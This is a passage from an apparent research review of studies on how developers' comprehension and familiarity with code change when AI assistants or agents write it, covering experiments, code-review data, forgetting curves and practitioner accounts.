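Comprehension also varied with how students reviewed the agent's edits. The six students who sometimes let edits through by typing their next prompt averaged 0.62 over all the questions. The 20 who accepted all changes with one click averaged 0.66, as did the 15 who rejected edits or changed them by hand. The seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 0.78. Some students belong to more than one of these groups. The students with the chatbot averaged about 0.84 over the four types of question.

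Careful reviewers came fairly close to people who had written their code. These reviewers had also scored highest on the quiz of web skills, but the pattern held when Balepur and colleagues took that into account. What a developer retains from review mattered a great deal in the simple model of knowledge gained and lost, and it seems to vary considerably with how carefully she reviews, although seven students are a small sample.

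Comprehension also varied with how students wrote their prompts. Nearly four fifths of their prompts to the agent just passed on the requirements. The 25 students who wrote such prompts averaged 0.65 on the comprehension questions, while the nine who sometimes translated the requirements into technical terms averaged 0.74, though the two groups had similar web skills. Oertel and colleagues also found that people who copied the task description into the chat tended to understand the code less well. A person needs some idea of how the code works to phrase a request in terms of it, so the more technical prompts may reflect understanding as much as cause it.

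Students who used the agent knew they understood their code less well, and their ratings of their own understanding tracked their scores. They still preferred the agent. Several said they felt no need to look at the changes because they could see the game working.

### Recall two days later

The first two experiments tested participants within the same session. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) also questioned participants after 48 hours. It analysed results from 55 first-year computer science students, who had half an hour to complete three short C functions. Of these, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group's programs scored 89% on automated tests, compared with 69% for the Google group's.

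All the students then answered ten questions from memory, some about general programming concepts and others about details of the solutions they had just submitted. Students with ChatGPT scored 41% and the others scored 53%. Two days later, they scored 39% and 52% on the same questions.

In one question, students had to write down a line of their own code. Immediately after the session, 85% of those without AI did so accurately, against 48% of those with ChatGPT. After two days, the figures were 65% and 45%. The number who could recall nothing was one both times among students without AI, but rose from seven to twelve among those with ChatGPT.

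The overall scores show that the students with ChatGPT learned less, with no sign that they forgot faster. This supports the simple model's assumption that developers forget code they wrote and code they reviewed at the same rate, but only slightly, because two days is a short time and the first set of questions gave everyone a chance to rehearse. The rise from seven to twelve counts against this assumption, but Bergh and colleagues did not test it statistically.

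The students with ChatGPT also spent less time on the tasks, about 16 minutes against 24. They spent 68% as long as the others and scored 77% as high on the immediate questions, so less time with the code could explain the whole loss. Bergh and colleagues decided against adjusting for time because finishing sooner is one of ChatGPT's effects. That is the right choice for measuring the total effect, but the reason for the loss matters to an overseer. She could recover much of her familiarity by spending some of the minutes she saved on reading the code if time is what counts, but extra reading would help her less if people have to work out a solution to remember it.

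Of the 29 students with ChatGPT, fifteen pasted in the instructions or the starting code and accepted the result. The other fourteen wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues do not report separate recall scores for the two groups. The average combines them, so it may understate how much recall the first fifteen lost.

### Longer projects, newer agents and teams

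All three experiments used tasks that took less than an hour. Even the web game averaged only about 125 lines of program logic when built with the agent. A mental model of a company's system takes months to build, and no participant had one to draw on or lose. The experiments show how much people learn from a first encounter with a small program, which is one part of familiarity with a codebase.

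Most of the participants were students. The little evidence here on experience doesn't show that professionals learn more from reading a diff, though they might, because they can relate it to patterns they already know. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, each additional year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time per error, after controlling for self-rated skill. With 35 participants and a simple exercise, this result may reflect the sample more than the effect of experience.

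The models were well behind those that developers use in late 2026, and it is unclear how newer ones would change the results. Oertel and colleagues note that a more capable model leaves people with less to correct, which could reduce what they learn. But its code might also match their expectations better and be easier to follow. Newer agents can also produce thousands of lines in the time these participants had for a few functions, which is too much for anyone to read with equal care.

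The field study *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) followed 18 pairs of students who had a week in autumn 2026 to build an application with current agents. The median application had about 11,000 lines of code. Of the 33 students who answered a survey afterwards, 58% disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague, 61% said they did not know where each feature was in the code, and 55% said they could not modify the code without the agent. Half had read no more than 30% of the generated code before accepting it. Those who had read more tended to report knowing the code better.

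These are students' own judgements, and no comparison group built a similar application by hand. The course also required at least 100,000 lines of code, which encouraged volume over understanding. Some students would have struggled without AI too. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a study from before AI coding tools were common, in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests had trouble explaining them. The two studies asked different students different questions, so we cannot subtract one figure from the other, but it would be wrong to attribute the full 58% to agents.

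Sarne and colleagues also examined 247 students on programs they had written for an operating systems course, where they were free to use AI. An automated examiner asked each student about particular lines of their program. How well the students explained their code was unrelated to its quality. At least among students, then, clean code that passes its tests is little evidence that its author could maintain it.

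None of the three experiments involved a team. In a company, a developer who has forgotten how a module works can ask the colleague who reviewed it, and the colleague's questions may help the developer remember. The pairs in the study by Pinto and colleagues come closest to a team in this research. In most pairs, the partner who had submitted more of the changes felt more strongly that the code was theirs, but did not report knowing it any better. If teams behave the same way, the person everyone regards as a module's owner may not know it any better than their colleagues do.

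The experiments also don't show how a gap in understanding changes over months. An overseer may close it as she traces faults and answers users' questions, or it may widen if each new change by an agent builds on earlier ones that she only half understood. The participants began with an empty file or a few lines of starting code, so they had no earlier knowledge of the code to draw on, unlike a developer who wrote her system by hand before adopting agents.

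## Experiments on unfamiliar code and libraries

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether newcomers to a codebase still become familiar with it when an AI makes many of the changes for them. The researchers gave people an unfamiliar codebase or library to work on, with or without AI, and then asked them questions about it. The results are relevant to what the developer with the billing system would learn about her refunds module by having an AI add a feature to it.

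The main experiments compare newcomers who use AI with newcomers who don't. They have no group that answered the questions without working on the code, so they cannot show how much familiarity either group of newcomers gained from the work.

### More work done, but no more understanding

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 computer science graduate students add two features to a 3,818-line web application for sports data. The students had 30 minutes for the first feature, without AI, and 30 minutes for the second, with GitHub Copilot. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the application, such as which files a new error message would involve and what removing a certain block of code would do.

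With Copilot, students completed the first part of a feature in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on the comprehension questions with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer but earned 5 of the 15 points for comprehension.

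A null result from 15 people is weak evidence that Copilot makes no difference. If we assume a moderate correlation of 0.5 between each student's two scores, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The order of the conditions is another problem, because students used Copilot after half an hour in the same application, which should have raised their second score. It did not rise, so Copilot may have done some harm that the extra familiarity concealed. But students may also have been tired by then, and Qiao and colleagues accept that the order could have biased the result in either direction.

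A study with a larger codebase and separate groups also found little difference in average comprehension. Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, gave 21 computer science students up to two hours to add user registration to a shopping site. The task required changing at least five files in a codebase of almost 250. Six of the eleven students who could use ChatGPT finished, as did four of the ten who could only search the web. Everyone then sketched how the relevant parts of the system fit together and answered detailed questions about them. On a scale from 0 to 1, comprehension averaged 0.59 for the students with ChatGPT and 0.62 for the others.

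The students then had to add a login feature to the same system, without AI or the web. The new task had much the same structure as the first, so anyone who had learned how the system worked should have found it easier. Only one of the eleven students who had used ChatGPT and two of the other ten finished it, so very few in either group had come to know the codebase well after two hours of work on it.

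The same research group gave a very similar registration task, in a codebase of 35,000 lines, to ten advanced students with some industry experience. Three of the five participants with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it (Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT*). Both groups had the same comprehension grades: one high, three medium and one low. Among participants with a medium grade, two of the three with ChatGPT finished, compared with none of the three without it. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest how AI can raise output without raising understanding. ChatGPT supplied some of what these participants didn't know, so they could finish without learning it.

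A developer who learns as much per hour but finishes features twice as fast learns half as much about each one, unless she spends the saved time studying the code. A team can therefore become less familiar with its codebase as output rises, as in the simple model of knowledge gained and lost.

### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a clear loss. Shen did the work as a fellow at the AI company Anthropic, where Tamkin is a researcher. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the complete solution if asked. All participants knew a quiz would follow, but were told to work as fast as possible.

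According to Anthropic's summary, participants with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference in scores is statistically significant (p = 0.01) and fairly large, at about three quarters of a standard deviation. Participants with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, though that difference could be due to chance.

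The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned this skill from their own mistakes. The median participant ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. Many of the extra errors came from misusing Trio, for example by starting an operation and never waiting for its result, and people had to understand the library to fix them. This explanation fits Bainbridge's argument about feedback. But the researchers had not planned the comparison between question types, and they did not vary the number of errors independently of access to the assistant.

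This experiment measured how well people learn a library, not how well they know their own system. Trio works the same way in every program that uses it, and anyone can read its documentation. The quiz covered seven Trio concepts and did not test whether people understood why a particular system was built the way it was. The result matters to an overseer mainly when an agent uses a library that nobody on the team knows, because she then has to judge code whose typical faults she has never seen.

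The 15-point loss does not necessarily conflict with the results on whole codebases, since it is just within the range consistent with the data from Qiao and colleagues. The tasks may also explain part of the difference. In an early trial of the Trio experiment, people without AI lost time on ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints to the main study. Participants then struggled mostly with the material the quiz tested. In a large codebase, people without AI can struggle for a long time and learn little about the system. One participant in the study by Anderson and colleagues spent half an hour searching the web for the syntax of a database command. If ChatGPT spares people that kind of search, they lose less by using it.

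### Experienced developers and a contrary result

Among people new to Trio, general coding experience did not seem to prevent lower scores with AI. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, although only four people had coded for three years or less.

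*How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, an article in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, summarises an experiment with 69 people, from undergraduates to working professionals. Each did one programming task with AI and one without, then answered questions about the code they had just written. AI reduced the odds of a correct answer by 42%. The effect was significant only for open questions, such as why they had implemented something a certain way, which is similar to what a reviewer needs to know. Professionals and researchers also did worse with AI, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

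In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers worked on an unfamiliar application for up to two and a quarter hours and explained their solution after each task. All ten used Copilot, so the study cannot show what they would have understood without it. Senior developers might well gain more from AI in an unfamiliar system because they know what to ask, but they might also accept more code unread because it looks familiar. The experiments are too small to show whether either effect occurs.

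AI can also help people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) tested students on material they had studied with or without AI. Without AI, one study session raised scores by about one standard deviation. Access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Students with access were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of their initial advantage may not reflect learning.

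That experiment did not involve code, and its participants were there to study. The students in the Copilot experiment had been told to build features, and nobody had asked them to understand the application. Ten of the 15 said that Copilot had not helped them understand it, and one said they had used it to search the codebase, not to explain it. Developers at work also usually have a feature to deliver and no test of their understanding afterwards. They will learn little about a codebase from an AI that can explain it well if they only ask for changes.

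### Does active engagement cause understanding?

All three main experiments found large differences in understanding among people who used the same AI. The participants who understood more had generally asked for explanations, worked out their own plan or gone back to inspect the code, while those who understood less had tended to let the AI do the work. None of the experiments assigned people to a way of working, so they don't establish that developers can keep their understanding by engaging more actively.

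Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the participants who had the assistant and sorted 24 of them into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
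| Left all the code to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or concepts averaged about 69%, close to the 67% average of participants who had no AI. They might still have scored higher without it, because the group without AI included both strong and weak programmers. If the twelve were the stronger half of the AI group, the fair comparison is with the stronger half of the other group, which must have averaged above 67%. AI could then have lowered everyone's score, including that of people who used it thoughtfully.

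The people who repeatedly asked for fixes sent between five and 15 queries each, took the longest and scored the lowest. Relying on the assistant may have kept them from learning, but they may equally have kept asking because they did not understand Trio in the first place. Similarly, the seven who asked only about concepts may have understood more to begin with.

In the recordings, nine participants retyped the assistant's code by hand and nine pasted it, and the two groups' quiz scores did not differ notably. Any benefit from engaging with the code seems to come from working out the answer rather than copying it by hand, as with the word pairs in research on the generation effect.

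Qiao and colleagues compared the eight of their 15 students who best understood the application after using Copilot with the other seven. The eight went back to inspect the code after an edit 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the seven. This gap overstates the difference in habits, because the eight also spent more time writing code and switched between activities more often. After any given edit, the eight inspected code next 41% of the time, and the seven 20%. The seven spent 24% of the session reading Copilot's replies, three times the share for the eight, so reading what an AI has written about code may teach people less than examining the code itself.

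The difference in inspection is still large, and inspection could plausibly help, because a student who checks how a change fits the surrounding code has to compare that code with what she thought it did. But a student who already understands the code also finds it easier to inspect. The researchers acknowledge that ability could explain both the inspection and the scores. They divided the students by their scores with Copilot alone. Comparing how often each student inspected the code with how much that student's score changed between the two halves would have been more informative, because a strong programmer should do well in both halves.

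The contrast looks even starker in the study by Alakmeh and colleagues, but it partly reflects how they grouped the 21 students. They classified eight as "AI-steered", meaning that the AI was in charge of the work. These students averaged 0.36 for comprehension. Ten "understanding-gated" students, who formed their own picture of the system and a plan before turning to AI for help with the code, averaged 0.76. Three "self-sufficient" students, who could do everything themselves, averaged 0.73. The researchers used the students' sketches and answers about the system to sort them, so the groups were bound to differ in comprehension. Three of the eight AI-steered students had no access to ChatGPT. The researchers put them in that group because they showed signs of dependence, such as frustration at having to work without it.

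Of the five AI-steered students who did have ChatGPT, four finished the registration feature, but none could then add the login feature alone. This shows how someone can complete a change and remain an outsider to the code. It is only limited evidence about engagement, because none of the ten understanding-gated students finished the login feature either. They knew how the system fit together but got stuck on details of the programming tools. Only the three self-sufficient students succeeded, and they had the skill to write the code as well as an understanding of the system.

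Among people who used Balepur and colleagues' agent, novices' programs were as accurate as experts', but the novices understood them less well, so prior skill does affect understanding. But the careful reviewers' advantage remained after the adjustment for web skills, so skill may not explain all of it. That adjustment cannot account for motivation, and someone who cares how a program works will probably both read it more carefully and remember it better.

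*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes the tool that researchers assign from how much of the thinking people do themselves. In the studies it reviews, researchers had randomised the tool but never the amount of thinking. The closest to a causal test is a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school maths students. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had practised without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions produced no detectable loss.

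Students were randomly assigned to tutors, so differences in their ability or motivation cannot explain this result. It supports the view that people learn more when the AI leaves some of the work to them, but it does not show that students who got hints learned more than students who had no AI. Solving a maths problem from a hint is also a different task from checking a finished change to a codebase, because an agent delivers the solution first and the developer then has to decide how much of the thinking to do.

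## What familiarity with a codebase is worth to a developer or reviewer

Experiments so far suggest that people who rely on AI often know less about the code, but these experiments don't show how much harder this makes it to fix or review the code later. One way to estimate this is to compare people who know a system well with skilled people who don't. The difference in their performance is roughly the most that an in-house overseer could lose by leaving the code to agents, because even if she forgot everything about it, she would still have the skills of a competent outsider.

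### Fixing small faults

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made a comparison of this kind as a side experiment in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The main study rated AI systems by the length of the tasks they could complete, and METR paid contractors to find out how long such tasks take people. The contractors were skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience.

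To see how AI systems performed on real work, the researchers also took five recent issues (reported faults or requested changes) from one of METR's own repositories. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took to resolve the issues, and had contractors attempt some of them. Maintainers then graded the contractors' work as they would a pull request. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so the table has six rows.

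| Issue | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Difference (minutes) | Grade of contractor's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 76 | 1 |
| 8 | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 93 | 0.25 |
| 9, first part | 235 | none given | | | |
| 9, second part | 5 | 69 (slightly different version) | 13.8 | 64 | 1 |
| 10 | 20 | none given | | | |
| 11 | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 88 | 0.75 |

Kwa and colleagues summarise the gap as 5 to 18 times. A grade of 1 meant the work could be merged as it was, 0.75 meant it could be merged despite small blemishes, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first.

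The value of familiarity is clearest in issue 11, which required only simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. Issue 8 was little more than one sentence stating that a statistical procedure did not reweight runs. A maintainer knew what that meant and where to make the change, but the contractor worked on it for nearly two hours and still produced something that could not be merged.

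The sample is only four comparisons, all from one repository, with one contractor time in each. Three of the four maintainer times are five minutes, so small differences in them change the ratios considerably. If the maintainer had needed seven minutes for issue 1, the ratio would have been below 12 instead of 16.

The ratios probably also overstate what an overseer could lose. Some contractors did not know the tools and techniques used in the repository. They asked what a data management program was or needed reminding how a statistical method worked. An overseer would still know her company's tools even if she no longer knew its code. Contractors also had to learn METR's procedures. In recordings of other tasks, which were five to 15 minutes long, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit their answers. However, the ratios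 do not account for the quality of the work, and two of the four contractors did worse work than the maintainers despite taking much longer.

### Longer tasks and the cost of context

Some readers of the paper objected to applying these ratios to longer work. The maintainers had spent months learning the repository before doing jobs that took a few minutes. On a job that takes an insider a month, a newcomer could learn the system along the way. The objectors guessed that the newcomer might need two months, or six in an especially difficult field, but not the 5 to 18 months that the ratios imply. The machine learning researcher Samuel Albanie similarly attributed most of the gap to the maintainers' prior learning, and asked for a study measuring learning time and working time separately.

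The argument amounts to a simple formula:

outsider time = context time + task time

Task time is how long the change takes someone who already knows the system. The formula assumes that an outsider works as fast as an insider once she has learned what she needs. For issue 1, the contractor's 81 minutes were 76 minutes of context time and five of task time. If the same 76 minutes were enough for a task that takes an insider three eight-hour days, the outsider would need 25 hours and 16 minutes instead of 24 hours. She would take about 5% longer than the insider, compared with about 16 times as long on issue 1.

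The few measurements available fit this account. The ratios in the table range from 5.7 to 18.6, but the differences range only from 64 to 93 minutes. The table can't show what happens on long tasks because the 235-minute job has no contractor time.

Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from popular open-source projects. Annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues estimated at less than 15 minutes. Their geometric mean was about 33 minutes, compared with 3.9 for the middle of the annotators' range. On two issues estimated at one to four hours, they averaged 132 minutes, compared with 120 for the middle of the range. The ratio of contractors' time to estimated time fell from more than eight on the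 short issues to 1.1 on the long ones. But the times for engineers who knew the code are only estimates, and the sample has only two long issues.

Context time would be longer than 76 minutes for most three-day tasks, though. Issue 1 concerned an error in one step that drew charts, so the contractor could ignore most of the repository. If the billing company wanted to charge customers in several currencies, whoever made the change would have to understand payments, refunds, invoices and the nightly accounts job, and how each depends on the others. Two modules have one such relationship and six have up to 15. Many of these relationships will be trivial, and the later modules are easier to learn because they resemble the earlier ones, but context time will still tend to grow with the number of modules a change affects.

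An outsider who needs three days of learning before starting a three-day task takes twice as long as an insider. The objectors' guesses also allow for learning time to grow with the length of the task. A newcomer who takes two to six months over a job that takes an insider one month has spent one to five months acquiring context. On this view, the ratio of the outsider's time to the insider's shrinks on longer tasks, but the time lost becomes much larger.

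An employee who spends time learning a codebase normally saves at least that much time on later tasks, but an overseer of AI agents does so only if she remembers what she learned and agents have not since replaced the code. She could also learn the code faster by asking an agent to explain it. That would make lost familiarity quicker to regain, provided that the agent could find the reasons for the design and she could tell when its explanation was wrong.

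The objection also assumes that a person does the whole task. When an agent writes the code, the person's share may be an hour of review, and the time spent learning context is again large by comparison. As an invented example, suppose a change takes an insider 24 hours to write or one hour to review, and an outsider needs four extra hours of learning for either job. The outsider would take 28 hours to write it, 17% longer than the insider, but five hours to review it, five times as long. A reviewer may need less context than an author, but the example shows why an argument about long programming tasks applies poorly to reviewing agents' work.

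### Reviewing changes

Kwa and colleagues also timed people as they graded AI systems' solutions to the METR issues, which is close to what an overseer does. Contractors took an average of eight minutes per solution and maintainers took 3.5, a ratio of about 2.3. This is much smaller than the ratios for fixing the issues. One reason may be that each issue had several solutions, so anyone who graded more than one had to learn about the issue only once.

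A more important reason is that contractors could give a score without understanding the code, but had to understand enough of it to make a fix work. Kwa and colleagues report that contractors' scores were much less consistent than maintainers', with correlations of 50–60% compared with 88–91%. When a reviewer loses familiarity, the quality of her decisions may therefore suffer more than her speed. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people who had never seen the code also missed more errors and took longer.

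The largest study of reviewers' familiarity, *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (Bosu, Greiler and Bird, 2015), analysed about 1.5 million review comments on five products at Microsoft. The researchers first interviewed seven developers about which comments they found useful, then trained a program to recognise such comments. The program relied mainly on whether the author of a change later edited code within one line of the comment. It misclassified about one comment in six.

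When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32–37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65–71% for people who had reviewed it before. The share rose until about the fifth review, then levelled off at 70–80%. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports similar figures from Microsoft, with 33% of comments useful at first and 67% by the third review of the same part of the code. Greiler worked on both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

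Having changed a file made less difference than having reviewed it. In Bing, 60% of comments from reviewers who had never changed the file were useful, compared with 71% from those who had. In the email server Exchange, the figures were 62% and 63%. Reviewers who had changed a file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. Bosu and colleagues suggest this is because many teams had new developers review a file before letting them change it, so people who had changed a file had usually reviewed it too.

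These results are the best evidence here that people who oversee agents can stay familiar with the code. If two or three reviews of a file are enough to make someone a good reviewer of it, a developer who reads agents' changes every week should soon know the files well. But the reviewers at Microsoft read code written by people. They could ask the author why it was written that way, and many of them also wrote code for the same product. The figures measure what reviewing added to this experience, and reviewing may teach less to someone with no other contact with the code.

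Code authors did not count questions as useful if reviewers asked them only to understand the code, and newcomers ask many such questions. Some of the rise after the first review may therefore mean that reviewers had stopped asking these questions, rather than become better at finding faults. The measure also ignores faults that a reviewer does not mention. Czerwonka and colleagues report that only about 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain.

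Turzo and Bosu studied the open-source community OpenDev and found no significant association between the usefulness of a review and whether the reviewer had written or reviewed the files before. Bosu had led the Microsoft study, which did find one. In OpenDev, general coding experience had the largest positive effect, according to *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024). The Microsoft study looked at one factor at a time, and people reviewing a file for the first time were probably also more likely to be new to the company. New employees gave fewer useful comments in their first months. Some of the apparent benefit of knowing a file may therefore have come from knowing Microsoft's tools and conventions, and an overseer would keep that knowledge.

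### What maintainers object to in agents' code

An overseer's familiarity matters less if automated tests catch the faults she would have caught. METR investigated this in March 2026 with four active maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI.

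The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes, all of which had already been merged. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. They could give three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's standards. Poor quality made up a larger share of the objections for agents built on Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet than for those built on earlier Claude models.

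An earlier, smaller review by METR's own staff found similar faults. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes 15 pull requests by an agent for two large open-source projects. None was ready to merge. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that bringing these four up to standard would take an average of 26 minutes each.

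METR's staff, who were not maintainers of these projects, found the faults by comparing the agent's work with a maintainer's version, but a careful outsider with the project's guidelines could have found many of them too. Familiarity matters more for noticing that a change breaks code elsewhere or repeats something the system already does. The March study shows that somebody had to judge more than the test results, but it can't show how much more familiarity matters for noticing these problems, because no outsiders reviewed the same changes.

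The size of the problem has probably changed since the March study, whose newest agents used models from 2025. Those agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and METR thought that better instructions could resolve many of the objections. The changes were also small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, so they tested the maintainers' knowledge less than a large pull request would.

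### How fast developers forget code

How long a developer stays familiar with code she wrote depends partly on how fast she forgets it. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018) surveyed 60 open-source developers from ten projects. Each named a file they had worked on and, without looking at it, rated how well they knew it from 1 (barely knowing its purpose) to 9 (knowing its purpose, usage and structure). The researchers then looked up when and how often each developer had edited the file.

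They compared the ratings with a forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed in the nineteenth century:

R = e^(−t/s)

R is the share that a person still remembers, t is the number of days since they last worked on the material, and s is the strength of their memory. Among the 27 developers who had edited their file on only one day, the median s was 65. At that rate, a developer forgets half of a file in about 45 days and still remembers 37% after 65 days. When Krüger and colleagues asked all the participants how long it takes them to forget half of a file, the median answer was 30 days.

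This is much faster than the rate in the simple model of knowledge gained and lost, which assumed that a developer forgets 10% of the old code each quarter. With s at 65, she would forget about 75%. If the other numbers stay the same, a developer who writes all the new code settles at knowing about 22.5% of the codebase instead of 64%, and one who writes a tenth of it settles at 9% instead of 26%. The second still knows two fifths as much as the first, because faster forgetting reduces both figures by the same proportion. But after a developer switches to agents, her knowledge declines much faster, with about four fifths of the drop in the first quarter.

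The true rate for a working developer is probably between the two. Most developers return to the same files, and in the survey, people who had edited a file on more days knew it better (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match). The estimate also relies on self-ratings. Krüger and colleagues calculated each developer's rate from a single rating, assuming the developer had once known the whole file, rather than following anyone over time.

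People also felt more familiar with files in which they had written a larger share of the current code (correlation 0.55). Their familiarity had no detectable correlation with how closely they tracked other people's changes to the file (0.04). This is discouraging for an overseer, who mostly sees the code through changes she did not write. It also seems to conflict with the Microsoft study, in which people who had reviewed a file before wrote better comments on it. The survey's researchers suggest that some participants may have counted reading a notification as tracking a change. If so, the two results are compatible, and it matters a lot whether an overseer reviews agents' changes or only reads notifications about them. With 60 participants, the survey could also have missed a weak effect.

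### AI assistance for developers who know their code

Familiarity also affects how much a developer gains from AI. The best-known evidence is a METR trial of tools from the first half of 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years and made about 1,500 contributions each. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI.

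Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' deep familiarity with their projects. In terms of the formula, these developers had almost no context time for AI to save. An AI might have saved a contractor on METR's repository an hour by showing her where to make a change, but a maintainer already knew where and still had to check what the AI wrote. The trial included no newcomers to the same projects, so it can't separate the effect of familiarity from the effects of the projects' size and high standards, or of the tools' limits.

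The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because some developers refused to work without AI and so did not take part, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. The returning developers had a larger estimated speedup than the recruits, whereas one might expect a smaller one if AI still offered little to developers with deep familiarity, but the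 intervals overlap too much to support a conclusion either way.

Trials like these will become harder to interpret if developers lose familiarity with their own code. Each one compares how long a task takes the same people with and without AI. A maintainer who has let agents write her project for a year may have to learn about a module before changing it by hand, which would increase her time without AI. AI would then appear to save more time even if the tools had not improved. One participant in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR took such remarks as a sign of how much developers now expect from AI, but a developer who no longer knew the code would feel much the same.

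## What developers say in interviews, surveys and published accounts

Most of the experiments on understanding lasted an hour or two and used code that nobody had to maintain afterwards. Developers who have worked with agents for months on software they are responsible for can describe what happens later. Their accounts are weak evidence of how common or how large the loss of understanding is, because people with complaints are more likely to publish their experiences, and developers may not realise what they don't understand.

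### Published accounts

Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 practitioner sources, the widest collection of such accounts. Between May and September 2026 they searched Google and platforms such as LinkedIn, Medium and Reddit, followed references in the sources they found, added items they had already saved, and used an AI model to look for more. They found 135 candidates, of which 92 were relevant. They scored each source out of 10 on five criteria, such as whether the author gave evidence and whether the piece was mainly promotional, and kept those that scored at least 5. The final set includes 58 articles by practitioners and 11 by companies, but no forum threads qualified.

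The main search string required one of four phrases: "cognitive debt", "loss of understanding", "lack of understanding" or "understanding gap". A developer who wrote that she knew her code as well as ever would probably have used none of them, so the review can describe complaints about not understanding code but can't show how many developers share them. Tavantzis and colleagues acknowledge this. They don't report how many sources mention each theme, because they wanted to describe the accounts rather than estimate how common they are, and because people who blog about AI may be unusually enthusiastic or sceptical.

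The accounts are also not independent. Publication peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's first post, and many of the accounts respond to it. Storey is one of the review's nine authors, and the team used her posts, among others, to check that its search worked. The team left out pieces that only restated her position, but one person's experience can still appear several times. For example, in a post recommending Storey's, Willison mentioned getting lost in his own projects. Storey then cited him in her second post as someone who had experienced the problem himself, and nearly the same words appear in the review, attributed to one source.

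Developers say the loss of familiarity usually goes unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, until somebody has to change or explain it. They blame deadlines, the speed of the tools and the look of the code. One reviewer admitted that AI-assisted changes look so polished that he is inclined to think they are fine. Another developer pointed out that when a senior engineer leaves, some of her understanding survives in notes, messages and colleagues' memories, whereas an agent's knowledge disappears when its session ends. This would explain why nobody can say where the wait in the refunds module came from, even if the agent had a good reason for it.

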